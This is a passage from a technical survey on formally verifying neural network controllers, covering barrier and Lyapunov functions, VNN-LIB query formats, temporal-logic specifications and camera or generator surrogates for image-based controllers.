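The engineer writes the condition in a language called Vehicle. Its compiler translates the condition into a loss function for training, queries for Marabou and definitions for a theorem prover. For the car, it produces two linear queries, one for each side of the absolute value. It also converts values to the network's scale. The network takes readings scaled from the range −4 to 4 onto 0 to 1, so the limit of 3.25 becomes 0.90625 in the query. An engineer who did this by hand for each tool could easily prove one condition and use a different one.

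Inside the theorem prover, the network is a function without a definition, and the condition is an assumption about it. Daggitt and colleagues completed the crosswind proof in four provers: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. In Agda and Rocq, Vehicle can also check that the network file is still the one the solver verified. Teuber and colleagues joined their two proofs on paper. Vehicle automates the joining, but users must then trust its compiler as well as Marabou.

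The theorem prover can also handle functions that a network solver cannot. Daggitt and colleagues used Rocq to verify a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. Its network takes the drug's current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The concentration changes continuously and depends on all previous doses. The proof has about 1,200 lines and uses Rocq's libraries for derivatives, exponentials and interval arithmetic.

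### Splitting the step query with bridge predicates

Zhou and Tripakis leave both the plant and the network to automatic solvers, but they use a different solver for each. They link the two with a *bridge predicate*, a formula about the state s and the action a. The step condition holds if both of these claims do:

- If s is in R and a is the network's action in s, then the bridge predicate holds for s and a.
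- If the bridge predicate holds for s and a, the plant's next state is in R.

Bounds on the action alone would not be enough. For example, a counter might run from 0 to 3 and then return to 0, with the network outputting −1 to count up and 1 to reset. If the bridge predicate requires only that the action a is −1 or 1, it allows −1 at 3, which takes the counter to 4. It must also require the action at 3 to be 1.

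The algorithm builds the bridge predicate automatically, starting with R as a single box. Bound propagation computes a range for the network's actions on the box, and the SMT solver Z3 checks whether every action in that range keeps the system in R. If so, the box needs no further splitting. If every action in the range takes every state of the box out of R, then R is not invariant. Otherwise, the algorithm halves the box along each dimension and repeats the check on the pieces.

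They tested this on an object that moves in a plane according to x′ = x + 0.1 · a and y′ = y + 0.1 · b, where a and b are the network's outputs. The object must stay in a rectangle, and the proposed invariant is a slightly smaller rectangle. In a noisy version, an unknown factor between 0.5 and 1 multiplies both movements. The table lists some of the times, in seconds.

| ReLUs in the two layers | Z3 on the whole query | Split query | Split query, noisy version |
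|---|---|---|---|
| 32 each | 52 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 48 each | 410 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 56 each | 1,204 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 64 each | More than 3,600 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 128 each | More than 3,600 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,024 each | More than 3,600 | 1.9 | 5.2 |

The rectangle was invariant for every network except the noise-free one with 128 ReLUs per layer, for which the algorithm found states from which the object leaves the rectangle. The algorithm always finished in these tests, though in general it may keep splitting forever.

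The results also benefit from a simple plant. The network controls the object's position directly, so a rectangle can be invariant. A rectangle would not work for the braking car, because the rectangle's lower edge sets the same minimum gap at every speed. That edge has slope 0, which is below the required v/5 whenever the car is moving towards the obstacle.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

Instead of listing the inequalities of R, one can describe it by a single function h and take R to be the states with h ≥ 0. Such an h is a barrier function if it is negative on all unsafe states and, for some α > 0, satisfies

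dh/dt ≥ −α · h

everywhere in R. Under this condition, h can shrink towards zero at most exponentially, so it never becomes negative.

For the braking car, one can use h = gap − v²/10. If the speed changes at the rate a, then dh/dt = −v − v · a/5, and for a moving car the condition becomes

a ≤ 5 · (α · h/v − 1).

With α = 1 and a speed of 20 m/s, the car may keep its speed when the gap is 60 metres. At 50 metres it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 40 metres it must brake fully. A larger α permits later braking. With α = 10, the car may keep its speed until the gap shrinks to 42 metres.

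A Lyapunov function V proves that the system approaches a rest state, which an invariant alone does not. V is zero at the rest state, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every trajectory. In discrete time, V must satisfy V(s′) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(s) for some κ between 0 and 1, where s′ is the state that follows s. With κ = 0.1, V falls to about 0.5% of its initial value within 50 steps. The set of states where V < ρ is then also an invariant, provided the next state always stays in the region the proof covers.

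Li and colleagues show how to state these conditions for α,β-CROWN, which searches only boxes. The set R usually has a curved edge, so they choose a box and include membership in R as part of the query. The solver then looks for these violations:

| Function | Violation |
|---|---|
| Barrier function, continuous time | h ≥ 0 and dh/dt < −α · h |
| Lyapunov function, discrete time | V < ρ, and either V(s′) > (1 − κ) · V(s) or s′ is outside the box |
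| Lyapunov function, continuous time | V is between c₁ and c₂, and dV/dt > −κ · V |

In continuous time, one also has to show that no trajectory leaves through the sides of the box.

The lower limit c₁ excludes a small region around the rest state. V and its rate of change are both zero at the rest state, so any looseness in the bounds there would look like a violation, and the solver could keep splitting forever. With this region excluded, the proof shows that every trajectory starting with V ≤ c₂ enters the region V ≤ c₁ and stays there.

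If disturbances add at most ν to V in each step, the set V ≤ ρ stays invariant as long as ν ≤ κρ.

### Checking learned functions

Finding a barrier or Lyapunov function by hand is difficult for most nonlinear plants, so researchers often train a neural network to serve as one. The verification query may then contain two networks, the controller and the learned function. Training and checking usually alternate, and each violation the solver finds is added to the training data.

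A MILP solver can check a discrete-time Lyapunov function exactly if the plant, the controller and V are all piecewise linear. The query contains one copy of the controller and two of V, one for the current state s and one for the next state s′. In continuous time, the query contains the gradient of V multiplied by the plant's equations.

dReal accepts such products, as well as sines and tanh networks, but it is slow. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, compared it with bound propagation. Their method bounds the gradient layer by layer, using the McCormick inequalities for the products. It divides the state space into triangles, or their counterparts in higher dimensions, and splits those on which the bounds are inconclusive. Each row of the table is a different system, and all the barrier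 networks use tanh neurons.

| Hidden layers of the barrier network | Regions examined | Bound propagation | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | Timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | Timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | No comparison |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | No comparison |

Bound propagation proved all six barrier functions valid on a graphics card with only 6 GB of memory. The last row shows that network size matters less than the number of regions. Most splitting happened where the barrier function or the margin in its condition was close to zero.

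These are *control* barrier functions, which only require that, in each state, some available action satisfies the condition. The function gap − v²/10 is one for the braking car, because full braking always satisfies the condition, but this does not show that a particular network brakes. One can use such a function in a safety filter, a program that replaces any network action that violates the condition. To verify the network itself, one puts its action into the query, as in the table of violations above.

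*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) also tries to reduce the number of regions, by training networks with known limits on their second derivatives. On each box, the verifier combines this limit with the function's value and slope to bound the function. Halving the box's width reduces the bound's error by a factor of four, compared with a factor of two for a bound that uses only the function's value and a limit on its slope.

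*Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses dReal to check a quadratic Lyapunov function and α,β-CROWN to check a learned one.

For small ReLU networks, one can avoid bounding V. *Hyperlyve* (Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues, 2026) uses a Lyapunov function V with a single hidden layer. Each neuron switches on or off along a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions). V is linear between these boundaries, so checking that it is positive only requires its values at the corners of each region. The gradient is constant within a region, so the decrease condition becomes one optimisation problem over the plant's equations.

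In tests by Wayment and colleagues, Hyperlyve was significantly faster than existing verifiers on several benchmarks. But the approach depends on there being few state variables, because the number of regions can grow rapidly with dimension. 80 lines divide a plane into at most 3,241 regions, while 80 hyperplanes can divide six-dimensional space into about 326 million.

Wayment and colleagues describe the algorithm as sound and complete, which is true if every optimisation problem is solved exactly. Their program uses an optimiser that samples points in each region and is guaranteed to find the true maximum only in the limit of infinitely many samples. The program could therefore miss a violation and report an invalid Lyapunov function as verified. They plan to replace the optimiser with a formal verification method.

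## Specification languages and what each costs to check

A solver can only check claims written in a language it accepts. These languages differ in how many calls of the network a claim may contain, whether it can refer to time, and whether it can mix "for every" with "there is". The table shows how hard claims in each language are to check in the worst case, assuming ReLU networks and, for claims that refer to time, piecewise-linear plants.

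| Language | A claim it can express | A claim it cannot express | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNN-LIB 1 | For all speeds and gaps in these ranges, the acceleration stays between −3 and 1 | A larger gap never leads to a lower acceleration | NP-complete |
| VNN-LIB 2.0 | A larger gap never leads to a lower acceleration | For every state there is a safe action | NP-complete if linear, in ∃ℝ with products |
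| Linear temporal logic with a step limit | The car reaches G within 10 steps and avoids A until then | The car never enters A, however long it drives | NP-complete, measured against the number of steps |
| Linear temporal logic | On every run, the car eventually stays in G for good | From every reachable state, some run leads back to the start | Undecidable |
| Computation tree logic (CTL) | From every reachable state, some run leads back to the start | On every run, the car eventually stays in G for good | Undecidable; with a step limit, between PSPACE and coNEXPTIME |
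| First-order logic over the reals | For every state there is a safe action | The network's average output over this range is 0.5 | Decidable; doubly exponential with the standard method |

### VNN-LIB 1

VNN-COMP gives its queries to the tools in the VNN-LIB format. A version 1 query has two files. One contains the network in ONNX, a common exchange format for trained networks. The other lists constraints on the network's inputs and outputs in the syntax of SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes the constraints as a subset of quantifier-free linear real arithmetic. They are linear equations and inequalities joined by "and" and "or".

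Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, give an example from adaptive cruise control. The network reads the car's speed x₀, its speed x₁ relative to the car in front, and the distance x₂ between them. Its output y, the acceleration, should stay between −3 and 1. As usual, the query negates the claim:

0 ≤ x₀ ≤ 50, −50 ≤ x₁ ≤ 50, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 150, and (y < −3 or y > 1).

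Users have to do this negation by hand, and it is easy to get wrong. *TorchVNNLIB*, a developer's blog post about loading such files, gives an example that bounds two inputs and requires y₀ ≥ y₁. The post describes this as the claim that y₀ ≥ y₁ for all inputs within the bounds. Under the competition's convention, the solver looks for a single input within the bounds where y₀ ≥ y₁, so "unsatisfiable" would prove that y₀ < y₁ for every input within them.

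Checking that a larger gap never lowers the acceleration requires comparing two calls of the network, but a version 1 query can contain only one. Users get around this by merging two copies of the network into a single ONNX file. Roy and colleagues object that the merged file is not the one engineers deploy, and that solvers can no longer share bounds between the copies. Version 1 queries also cannot refer to hidden neurons.

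### VNN-LIB 2.0

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version in December 2025. A query now starts by declaring its networks, and it can declare one as equal to another. For the claim about gaps, one declares the cruise controller twice, with inputs x and x′ and outputs y and y′, and searches for values with

x₀ = x₀′, x₁ = x₁′, x₂ ≤ x₂′ and y > y′.

A query can also declare two networks with the same structure but different weights, for instance to compare a controller before and after retraining. It can name hidden layers so that constraints can refer to their values.

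Several steps of a control loop fit into this format if the equations of motion are simple enough. Each step gets its own copy of the network, and constraints link the copies. Bounds can represent the disturbance without a separate variable. For the unicycle's speed, v′ − v − 0.2 · (speed action) must lie between −0.00002 and 0.00002. The position update does not fit because it contains v · cos θ.

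Roy and colleagues give a grammar in which an elementary condition compares two expressions built from constants and network variables with addition, subtraction and multiplication. Variables can be multiplied together, so the language allows every polynomial condition with decimal coefficients, including x² + y² < 1. It excludes division, sines, exponentials and quantifiers. An engineer can still put a cosine into the network file, since ONNX has operators for sine and cosine, and α,β-CROWN can bound them there like any other layer.

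Few verifiers accept everything the grammar allows. The standard therefore defines logics, which are named subsets of the language, and a command for verifiers to report what they support. VNN-LIB's solver database collects these reports, and users can search it for verifiers that support polynomial arithmetic. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) describes solvers that support nonlinear constraints as "currently rare". N³V is one of the few solvers that support them.

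Every variable now has a type. With a type such as 32-bit floating point, the query covers the network as it runs, including rounding. The type "real" explicitly allows the solver to ignore rounding, so readers can see from the query that the proof may not cover the deployed network.

Version 2.0 also has a formal semantics, which defines exactly what each query means. Roy and colleagues formalised it in the theorem prover Agda. The semantics does not define the meaning of the network itself, because ONNX has no formal semantics yet. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the ONNX documentation for convolution describes the operation in a single sentence without a formula.

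### Normal forms

Many verifiers take one input region and one list of output constraints at a time. A tool therefore first converts the query into disjunctive normal form, which is a set of alternatives joined by "or", each containing only constraints joined by "and", and then runs the verifier on each alternative. The cruise-control query has two alternatives, y < −3 and y > 1. The query "the unicycle is outside the goal box at step 50" has eight, one for each side of the box.

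Conversion to disjunctive normal form can produce a very large formula when "and" joins several "or" conditions, because it has to list every combination of their alternatives. For example, if the unicycle must miss the goal at each of 50 steps and there are eight ways to miss it at each step, the formula lists 8⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁵. Conjunctive normal form, an "and" of conditions that contain only "or", can grow in the same way when "or" joins several "and" conditions.

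Adding a true/false variable for each alternative avoids the expansion. In a MILP, 400 such variables cover all 50 steps, and the solver selects which combinations to explore. SMT solvers do something similar, and so does Mosaic, which needed thousands of queries where full expansion could have produced trillions. A VNN-LIB query can't include these variables because it allows only variables that belong to a network, so the verifier has to add them.

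When "or" appears in both the input and output constraints, the numbers of alternatives multiply, so ten input boxes and nine output alternatives give 90 sub-queries. Most competition queries are too simple for this to matter. *TorchVNNLIB* reports that about 58% of the VNN-COMP 2024 files contained no "or", and another 24% had it only in the output constraints. VNN-LIB's Python package automatically converts queries for verifiers that need the older format.

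### Languages for people

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that much of this is a programming-language problem. A robustness claim that can be written in one line of mathematics takes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB 1 for a single image. Training tools use their own version of the same claim, and the versions can differ. Cordeiro and colleagues therefore argue that engineers should write a claim once, in a readable language, and let a compiler translate it.

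CAISAR and Vehicle are specification languages that can load a data set and state a claim about each item in it. CAISAR builds on WhyML, an existing language for program verification, and can pass one specification to all the leading verifiers. Vehicle, which produced the queries for the crosswind car, works with far fewer verifiers but checks the sizes of vectors and images before anything runs. VNN-LIB 2.0 has since fixed much of what Cordeiro and colleagues criticised, but it still doesn't support data sets or quantifiers.

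The compiler's main difficulty is that people use variables that VNN-LIB does not allow. Suppose a claim is about positive numbers a and b, but the network receives their sum p = a + b and difference q = a − b. The compiler has to work out that a = (p + q)/2 and b = (p − q)/2, then write the conditions in terms of p and q. If the network received only the sum, the algorithm of Daggitt and colleagues would stop with an error, because the sum alone does not determine a and b.

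Daggitt and colleagues' compiler also removes unnecessary copies of the network, each of which can increase the solving time exponentially. For example, the claim "f(a) > 0 and f(a) < 1" applies the network f to the same input twice, so it needs only one copy. The compiler translated all ten ACAS Xu properties into 42 queries in about half a second. They have not yet formally proved that the translation preserves the meaning of a claim.

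### Formulas with a time limit

Linear temporal logic adds operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary conditions. For example, a car reaches region G within 10 steps and avoids region A until then if, for some i from 0 to 10, the state at step i is in G and all earlier states are outside A. Written out for each i, this condition uses only "and", "or" and references to particular steps.

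There are two ways to violate it. Either the car is outside G at every step from 0 to 10, or it enters A at some step j without having been in G at any step up to j. If A and G are boxes, a MILP can express this as follows:

- The variables s₀ to s₁₀ hold the states, and ten copies of the network and the plant link them.
- A 0/1 variable qⱼ for each j from 0 to 10 selects the violation in which the car enters A at step j. One more variable, q*, selects the violation in which it never reaches G. Exactly one of these 12 variables is 1.
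- If qⱼ = 1, then sⱼ lies in A.
- For each step t, eight 0/1 variables stand for the sides of G, and a side's variable may be 1 only if sₜ lies beyond that side. Their sum must be at least q* + qₜ + … + q₁₀.

The last constraint keeps the car outside G for as long as the selected violation requires. The formula adds 12 + 88 = 100 binary variables, while ten copies of a network with 500 ReLUs can need up to 5,000. Most of the work of checking a time limit therefore comes from the copies of the network. The unicycle would also need enclosures for its sines and products.

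In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) use similar MILPs to verify systems with several agents, whose networks may have memory. They prove that verification is decidable for every formula with a time limit if linear inequalities, "and" and "or" can describe the whole system. Michael Akintunde, Alessio Lomuscio and colleagues had earlier unrolled networks with memory into ordinary ones, which grew quickly with the number of steps. Hosseini and colleagues encode the memory directly and use bound propagation to fix many of the binary variables in advance. Their method was faster than the previous best on every instance they tested, sometimes about ten times faster.

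### Writing the formula as a network

Signal temporal logic gives each formula a number, its robustness, as well as a truth value. A positive number means that the run satisfies the formula, and its size shows by what margin. Let gᵢ be positive when the state at step i is inside G, and aᵢ positive when it is outside A. "And" becomes a minimum and "or" a maximum, so the robustness of the until formula is the largest value, over all i, of

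min(gᵢ, a₀, …, aᵢ₋₁).

Suppose the limit is two steps, with g = −0.4, −0.1, 0.1 and a₀ = 0.3, a₁ = 0.05. The three minima are −0.4, −0.1 and 0.05. The largest is 0.05, so the car satisfies the formula by that margin. It reaches G at step 2 but passes close to A on the way.

ReLUs can compute maxima exactly, as in Bollig's small network, and minima in the same way:

min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

Navid Hashemi, Bardh Hoxha and colleagues used this in 2023 to turn any formula of signal temporal logic into a ReLU network (*A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties of Learning-enabled Control Systems*). If the controller and the plant are also ReLU networks, they can be combined with the formula's network into a single network that takes the starting state and outputs the robustness. The query then needs only the input ranges and the condition that the output is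 at most 0, which even VNN-LIB 1 can express.

The formula's part of the network stays small. Working backwards from the last step, one can compute the robustness as

ρₜ = max(gₜ, min(aₜ, ρₜ₊₁)),

which takes 20 operations for ten steps. If G is the unicycle's goal box and A a rectangle in the plane, computing the g and a values takes about 110 more. With at most three ReLUs per operation, this adds fewer than 400 ReLUs to the 5,000 in the copies of the controller, and no normal form is necessary.

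### Formulas without a time limit

Hosseini and colleagues prove that checking temporal formulas, like checking plain reachability, is undecidable without a time limit, but some cases remain solvable. A violation of "the car eventually reaches G" is an infinite run that never enters G. If such a run repeats itself, a solver can find it by searching for states s₀ to sₖ outside G in which sₖ equals an earlier state. This kind of run is called a lasso, and the endless loops that Marabou found in a navigation controller are examples. If the network has memory, its memory must repeat too.

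Finding no lasso does not rule out a run that stays outside G forever, because a run over the real numbers can do so without returning to exactly the same state. To prove that the system is always safe, Hosseini and colleagues use inductive invariants.

Linear temporal logic describes single runs, while CTL can also state that some continuation from a given point has a given property. For example, CTL can express "from every reachable state, some run leads back to the start", which could matter for a robot that must always be able to return to its charger. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Elena Botoeva, Panagiotis Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2020) studies such claims for ReLU agents in environments that can respond in more than one way. It shows that verifying these systems against full CTL is undecidable, again because CTL can express reachability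 without a time limit.

Verifying CTL formulas with a time limit is PSPACE-hard and belongs to coNEXPTIME, the class of problems whose violations have certificates of at most exponential length. Branching helps explain this complexity. If the environment has two possible responses at each step, there are 1,024 different runs of ten steps, and a single CTL formula can compare many of them. A sequential and a parallel algorithm based on MILP have been tested on a vertical collision-avoidance system and a small grid world.

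### For every state there is a safe action

Designers often want to know whether a safe controller exists. Suppose a car's sideways position y must stay between −3 and 3. In each step, the controller can shift it by an amount a between −1 and 1, and then the wind shifts it by an amount d between −0.5 and 0.5. A safe controller exists if, for every y between −3 and 3, there is an a such that, for every d, y + a + d is also between −3 and 3.

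Negating the claim leaves the problem of finding a y for which *every* a fails, but a MILP solver can only search for values that satisfy its constraints. Vehicle's compiler rejects specifications that alternate quantifiers in this way because, according to Daggitt and colleagues, both network solvers and VNN-LIB support only satisfiability queries.

Quantifier elimination solves the problem by removing one variable at a time. The wind can add or subtract at most 0.5, so the condition holds for every d exactly when −2.5 ≤ y + a ≤ 2.5. The action a now has two lower limits, −1 and −2.5 − y, and two upper limits, 1 and 2.5 − y. A suitable a exists exactly when no lower limit exceeds an upper one. Comparing all four pairs gives −3.5 ≤ y ≤ 3.5, which covers the whole road, so the claim is true.

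The computation needed for Fourier–Motzkin elimination grows quickly because eliminating each variable can roughly square the number of inequalities. Similar growth occurs in cylindrical algebraic decomposition.

Proposing a rule for choosing the action often reduces the computation needed. The rule a = −y/3 never exceeds the controller's limits and brings the car to 2y/3, which is at most 2 from the middle. Substituting the rule for "there is an a" leaves only "for every", so the negated claim is an ordinary query. The neural controller can also serve as the rule, as can full braking in the cruise-control example. If the check fails, another rule might still work. When the list of actions is finite, such as nine advisories to a pilot, the solver can search for a state in which all nine are unsafe. dReal's extension to "for every" can handle continuous actions directly, within its tolerance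 δ.

Grohe, Standke and colleagues, in *Query Languages for Neural Networks*, study what one could ask if solvers accepted every formula of first-order logic over the reals. Their language has a symbol F for the network's function and allows any mixture of quantifiers. It can express what a rejected loan applicant might want to know, namely the smallest change that would lead to approval. If a is the application and approval means an output above 0.9, the answer is an x with

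F(x) > 0.9 and, for every y with F(y) > 0.9, distance(x, a) ≤ distance(y, a).

Many of the usual verification claims can be written as linear formulas whose only quantifiers are "for every" at the start, and linear programming techniques can check these formulas. By Tarski's theorem, the full language is also decidable for ReLU networks. For a fixed query, checking takes time polynomial in the size of a quantifier-free formula for the network, but the degree of the polynomial can grow doubly exponentially with the number of quantifiers. This is consistent with the NP-hardness of verification, because a claim about all inputs needs a quantifier for each input variable, and the hard cases have many input variables. Grohe and colleagues regard the full language mainly as a standard for judging what other languages can express.

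An alternative to first-order logic over the reals is a language modelled on SQL, which treats the network as a table of neurons and weights. It can quantify only over neurons, but it can also add up values. Its queries can therefore identify which hidden neurons contribute little to an output, or compute the integral of the network's function, which first-order logic over the reals cannot do. For ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, the SQL-like language can also express every linear query of that logic, including those with alternating quantifiers. A piecewise-linear control loop with a fixed number of steps can be written as such a network. If the number of layers is unknown, the SQL-like language cannot express any nontrivial query about the network's function, because it has no recursion with which to evaluate the layers.

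## Camera models and image generators inside the query

In all the queries so far, the network received the state itself or a reading that could be off by a known amount. With a camera, the action becomes u(c(s)), where c turns the state of the world into an image. The query becomes much larger, because a colour image of only 32 × 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, while the unicycle's state has four. Bound propagation can handle that many inputs, as it does for image classifiers. The harder problem is that c has no formula, so nothing in the query connects the pixels with the state. If the pixels are left free, the solver can combine a car that is about to hit a wall with a picture of an empty road, so every controller would fail the safety check.

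### Balls of pixel changes

Most work on image networks avoids c by starting from one recorded image and letting each pixel change by at most ε. The allowed images form a ball around the recorded one, defined by linear constraints that give each pixel a lower and an upper limit. Tjeng and colleagues used these constraints for their digit classifier.

Such a ball describes sensor noise reasonably well but movement poorly. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) point out in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that a slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel, so a ball that covers the change has to be too large to be useful.

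Suppose a 16 × 16 image shows a black road (value 0) with a white vertical line one pixel wide (value 1). If the car drifts sideways and the line moves by one pixel, two pixels in each row change by 1. The limit ε must then be 1, and the ball contains every possible image. Limiting the Euclidean distance doesn't help either, because the shift changes 32 pixels, a distance of √32 or about 5.7, while erasing the line changes only 16 pixels, a distance of 4. Any ball that includes the shifted line therefore also includes a road with no line. Dusk causes a similar problem, since halving the brightness requires ε = 0.5, and that ball contains a uniformly grey image.

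The alternative is to replace c with a perception surrogate, a function g that the solver can handle. Its inputs are the state s and often a few extra variables z, called latents, that represent whatever else affects the image. The query then contains u(g(s, z)), where z can take any value in a box Z. The pixels remain in the query as intermediate results, like the outputs of hidden neurons. Engineers can derive g from the camera's geometry or train it on images.

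### Writing down the projection

In an ideal pinhole camera, a point X metres to the side and Z metres in front of the lens appears at

f · X/Z

from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length measured in pixels. With f = 400, a runway edge 20 metres to the side appears 10 pixels from the centre at a distance of 800 metres and 20 pixels from it at 400 metres. If the camera pitches by an angle θ, the point's height Y and distance Z become

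Y′ = Y · cos θ + Z · sin θ and Z′ = Z · cos θ − Y · sin θ,

so its vertical position f · Y′/Z′ is a ratio of expressions with sines and cosines. Writing c and s for the cosine and sine and multiplying by Z′ would make this a polynomial equation. But the camera also rounds each position to a whole pixel, which takes integer variables, and the query still has to include the network.

*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) avoids much of this for an aircraft approaching a runway. Its camera model produces black-and-white images that contain only the runway's two long edges. The paper replaces the aircraft's position and pitch with the image positions of an edge's two end points, (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂), and the number a₁b₂ − a₂b₁. This moves the sines, cosines and ratios from the camera model into the equations of motion for the new coordinates. The camera model then only has to determine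 which pixels the line between the two points crosses.

A line crosses a pixel if it crosses one of the pixel's four edges. The line and an edge cross when the endpoints of each lie on opposite sides of the other, so the test compares the signs of expressions that are linear in the five coordinates. Two numbers p and q have the same sign exactly when |p + q| = |p| + |q|, and |p| equals ReLU(p) + ReLU(−p). The camera can therefore be written as a ReLU network whose weights follow from the camera's dimensions, with no training. With this network in front of the controller, an ordinary network verifier can check the two together.

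Santa Cruz and Shoukry treat this network as identical to the pinhole camera, but the two must differ somewhere near the positions where the line only just touches a pixel. At those positions a black-and-white pixel jumps from 0 to 1, while the output of a ReLU network is continuous.

The camera network needs 68 ReLUs per pixel for each line, which comes to 17,408 for a 16 × 16 image, the size tested, and 68 million for a one-megapixel image. The controller had two layers of 128 neurons. Santa Cruz and Shoukry divided the new coordinates into 4,096 cubes and used a coarse model of the aircraft to work out how much the controller's output could vary within a cube without endangering the landing. A network verifier then checked whether the controller stayed within this limit, taking an average of 76 seconds per cube. At that rate all the cubes would take about 86 hours, but the published timings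 cover only two samples, of 100 and 500 cubes.

The model has no noise, no weather and nothing in view except the runway. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) extends the idea to any flat object of known shape, such as a runway marking or a stop sign, which it builds from eight polygons. The camera can move and turn in all six degrees of freedom, and other objects may be in view. Its model projects the corners of each polygon, determines which pixels lie inside and combines the results into a black-and-white image.

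They use this model to train a network that estimates the camera's position and orientation with a guaranteed maximum error. The guarantee requires that the whole object is visible, that positions producing the same image lie close together, and that the real image differs from the computed one by at most a fixed amount of pixel noise. This limit is again a ball of pixel changes, but it works better here because the geometry already accounts for movement, so the ball only has to cover the remaining differences.

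### Moving the parts of a picture

Estornell and colleagues start from a picture instead of a list of corners. They cut the picture into objects and assign each one a transformation, such as a rotation or a shift, that depends on the state. Their most complicated example is Acrobot, a standard control problem with two linked arms. The first arm's picture rotates by its joint angle θ₁. The second arm's picture rotates by θ₂. Because the second arm hangs from the end of the first, its picture also shifts by (r · cos θ₁, r · sin θ₁), where r is the first arm's length.

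For a given range of angles, an existing tool called DeepG bounds every pixel of each object from below and above by linear functions of the transformation's parameters. The objects then have to be layered into one image. If a mask α indicates how much of a pixel an object covers, the pixel's value is

α · (object) + (1 − α) ·.

The mask and the colours both vary with the state, so this formula contains products of unknowns. Bound propagation can enclose these products, and propagating the resulting bounds through the controller and the plant gives a box for the next state.

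Estornell and colleagues tested this on a pendulum, a cart with a pole, and Acrobot, using colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels, or 30,000 numbers. Bounding one such image took 4.3 seconds for the pendulum and 26 seconds for Acrobot. The sets were useful for several steps, then became looser, especially for Acrobot's second arm. Larger images also tended to give looser bounds, though each image size had its own controller, which may explain part of the difference.

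The method allows for changes in brightness and contrast too, but the tests only moved objects. It suits scenes made of known parts that move in the plane of the picture. It doesn't suit a car that turns and reveals its side, because the new view is not a rotated or enlarged version of the earlier picture.

### Training a generator to replace the camera

When nobody can write the geometry down, a neural network can learn it from pairs of states and images. In an early example, *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) trained a small decoder network to turn a car's distance from a lane marker and its yaw angle into a 16 × 16 image. A second network estimated the distance from the image. The query joined the two networks, and the solver dReal searched for a distance and an angle at which the estimate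 was wrong by 0.25 metres or more. The query therefore had two free variables instead of one for each of the 256 pixels.

dReal proved the estimates accurate in 218 of 400 cells, found errors in 56 and left 126 undecided. This took about 208 hours, although the decoder had only two hidden layers of 64 neurons. In another test, they added a latent for gaps in the painted line and loosened the tolerance to 0.5 metres, and dReal proved 89 of 242 cells. The queries covered single images only. They did not address where a car steered by these estimates would end up.

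Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) analysed a closed control loop in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. Their benchmark is an aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 m/s. The state is the aircraft's sideways distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ. A wing camera takes images, which software reduces to 8 × 16 grey pixels. A network estimates p and θ from these pixels, and a fixed linear formula turns the estimates into a steering angle φ. In each time step Δt, p changes by v · Δt · sin θ and θ by (v/L) · Δt · tan φ, where v is the speed and L the distance between the wheels.

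To replace the camera, Katz and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. A GAN trains a generator to produce images and a discriminator to tell them from real ones, each against the other. Two latent inputs represented variation at a fixed state, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. The verifiers of the time needed plain ReLU layers, so they trained a simpler network to copy the generator. The combined network had four inputs instead of 128.

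The analysis divided the states into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle in each and computed which cells the aircraft could reach next. From any start within 10 metres of the centreline and 10 degrees of the correct heading, the reachable set shrank to a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and then stopped changing. This final set is an inductive invariant, so the result holds for all time.

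### Emergency braking

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, reduced two sources of overapproximation in this method. Katz and colleagues had applied the extreme steering angles of a cell to the whole cell, ignoring how steering depends on the aircraft's position within it. They had also rounded the result up to whole cells after every step. Cai and colleagues combined the generator, controller and plant into one problem and unrolled it over two steps, which shrank the final set from 661 cells to 240.

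They also introduced a harder benchmark, in which a car has to brake for a stopped vehicle. The state consists of the distance d, up to 60 metres, and the speed v, up to 30 m/s. The plant is linear, with d′ = d − v · Δt and v′ = v − a · Δt, so the difficulty comes from the vision. A grid divides the states into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 m/s, and the controller acts 20 times a second. The task is to determine for each cell whether the car stops before d reaches zero, whatever images the generator produces.

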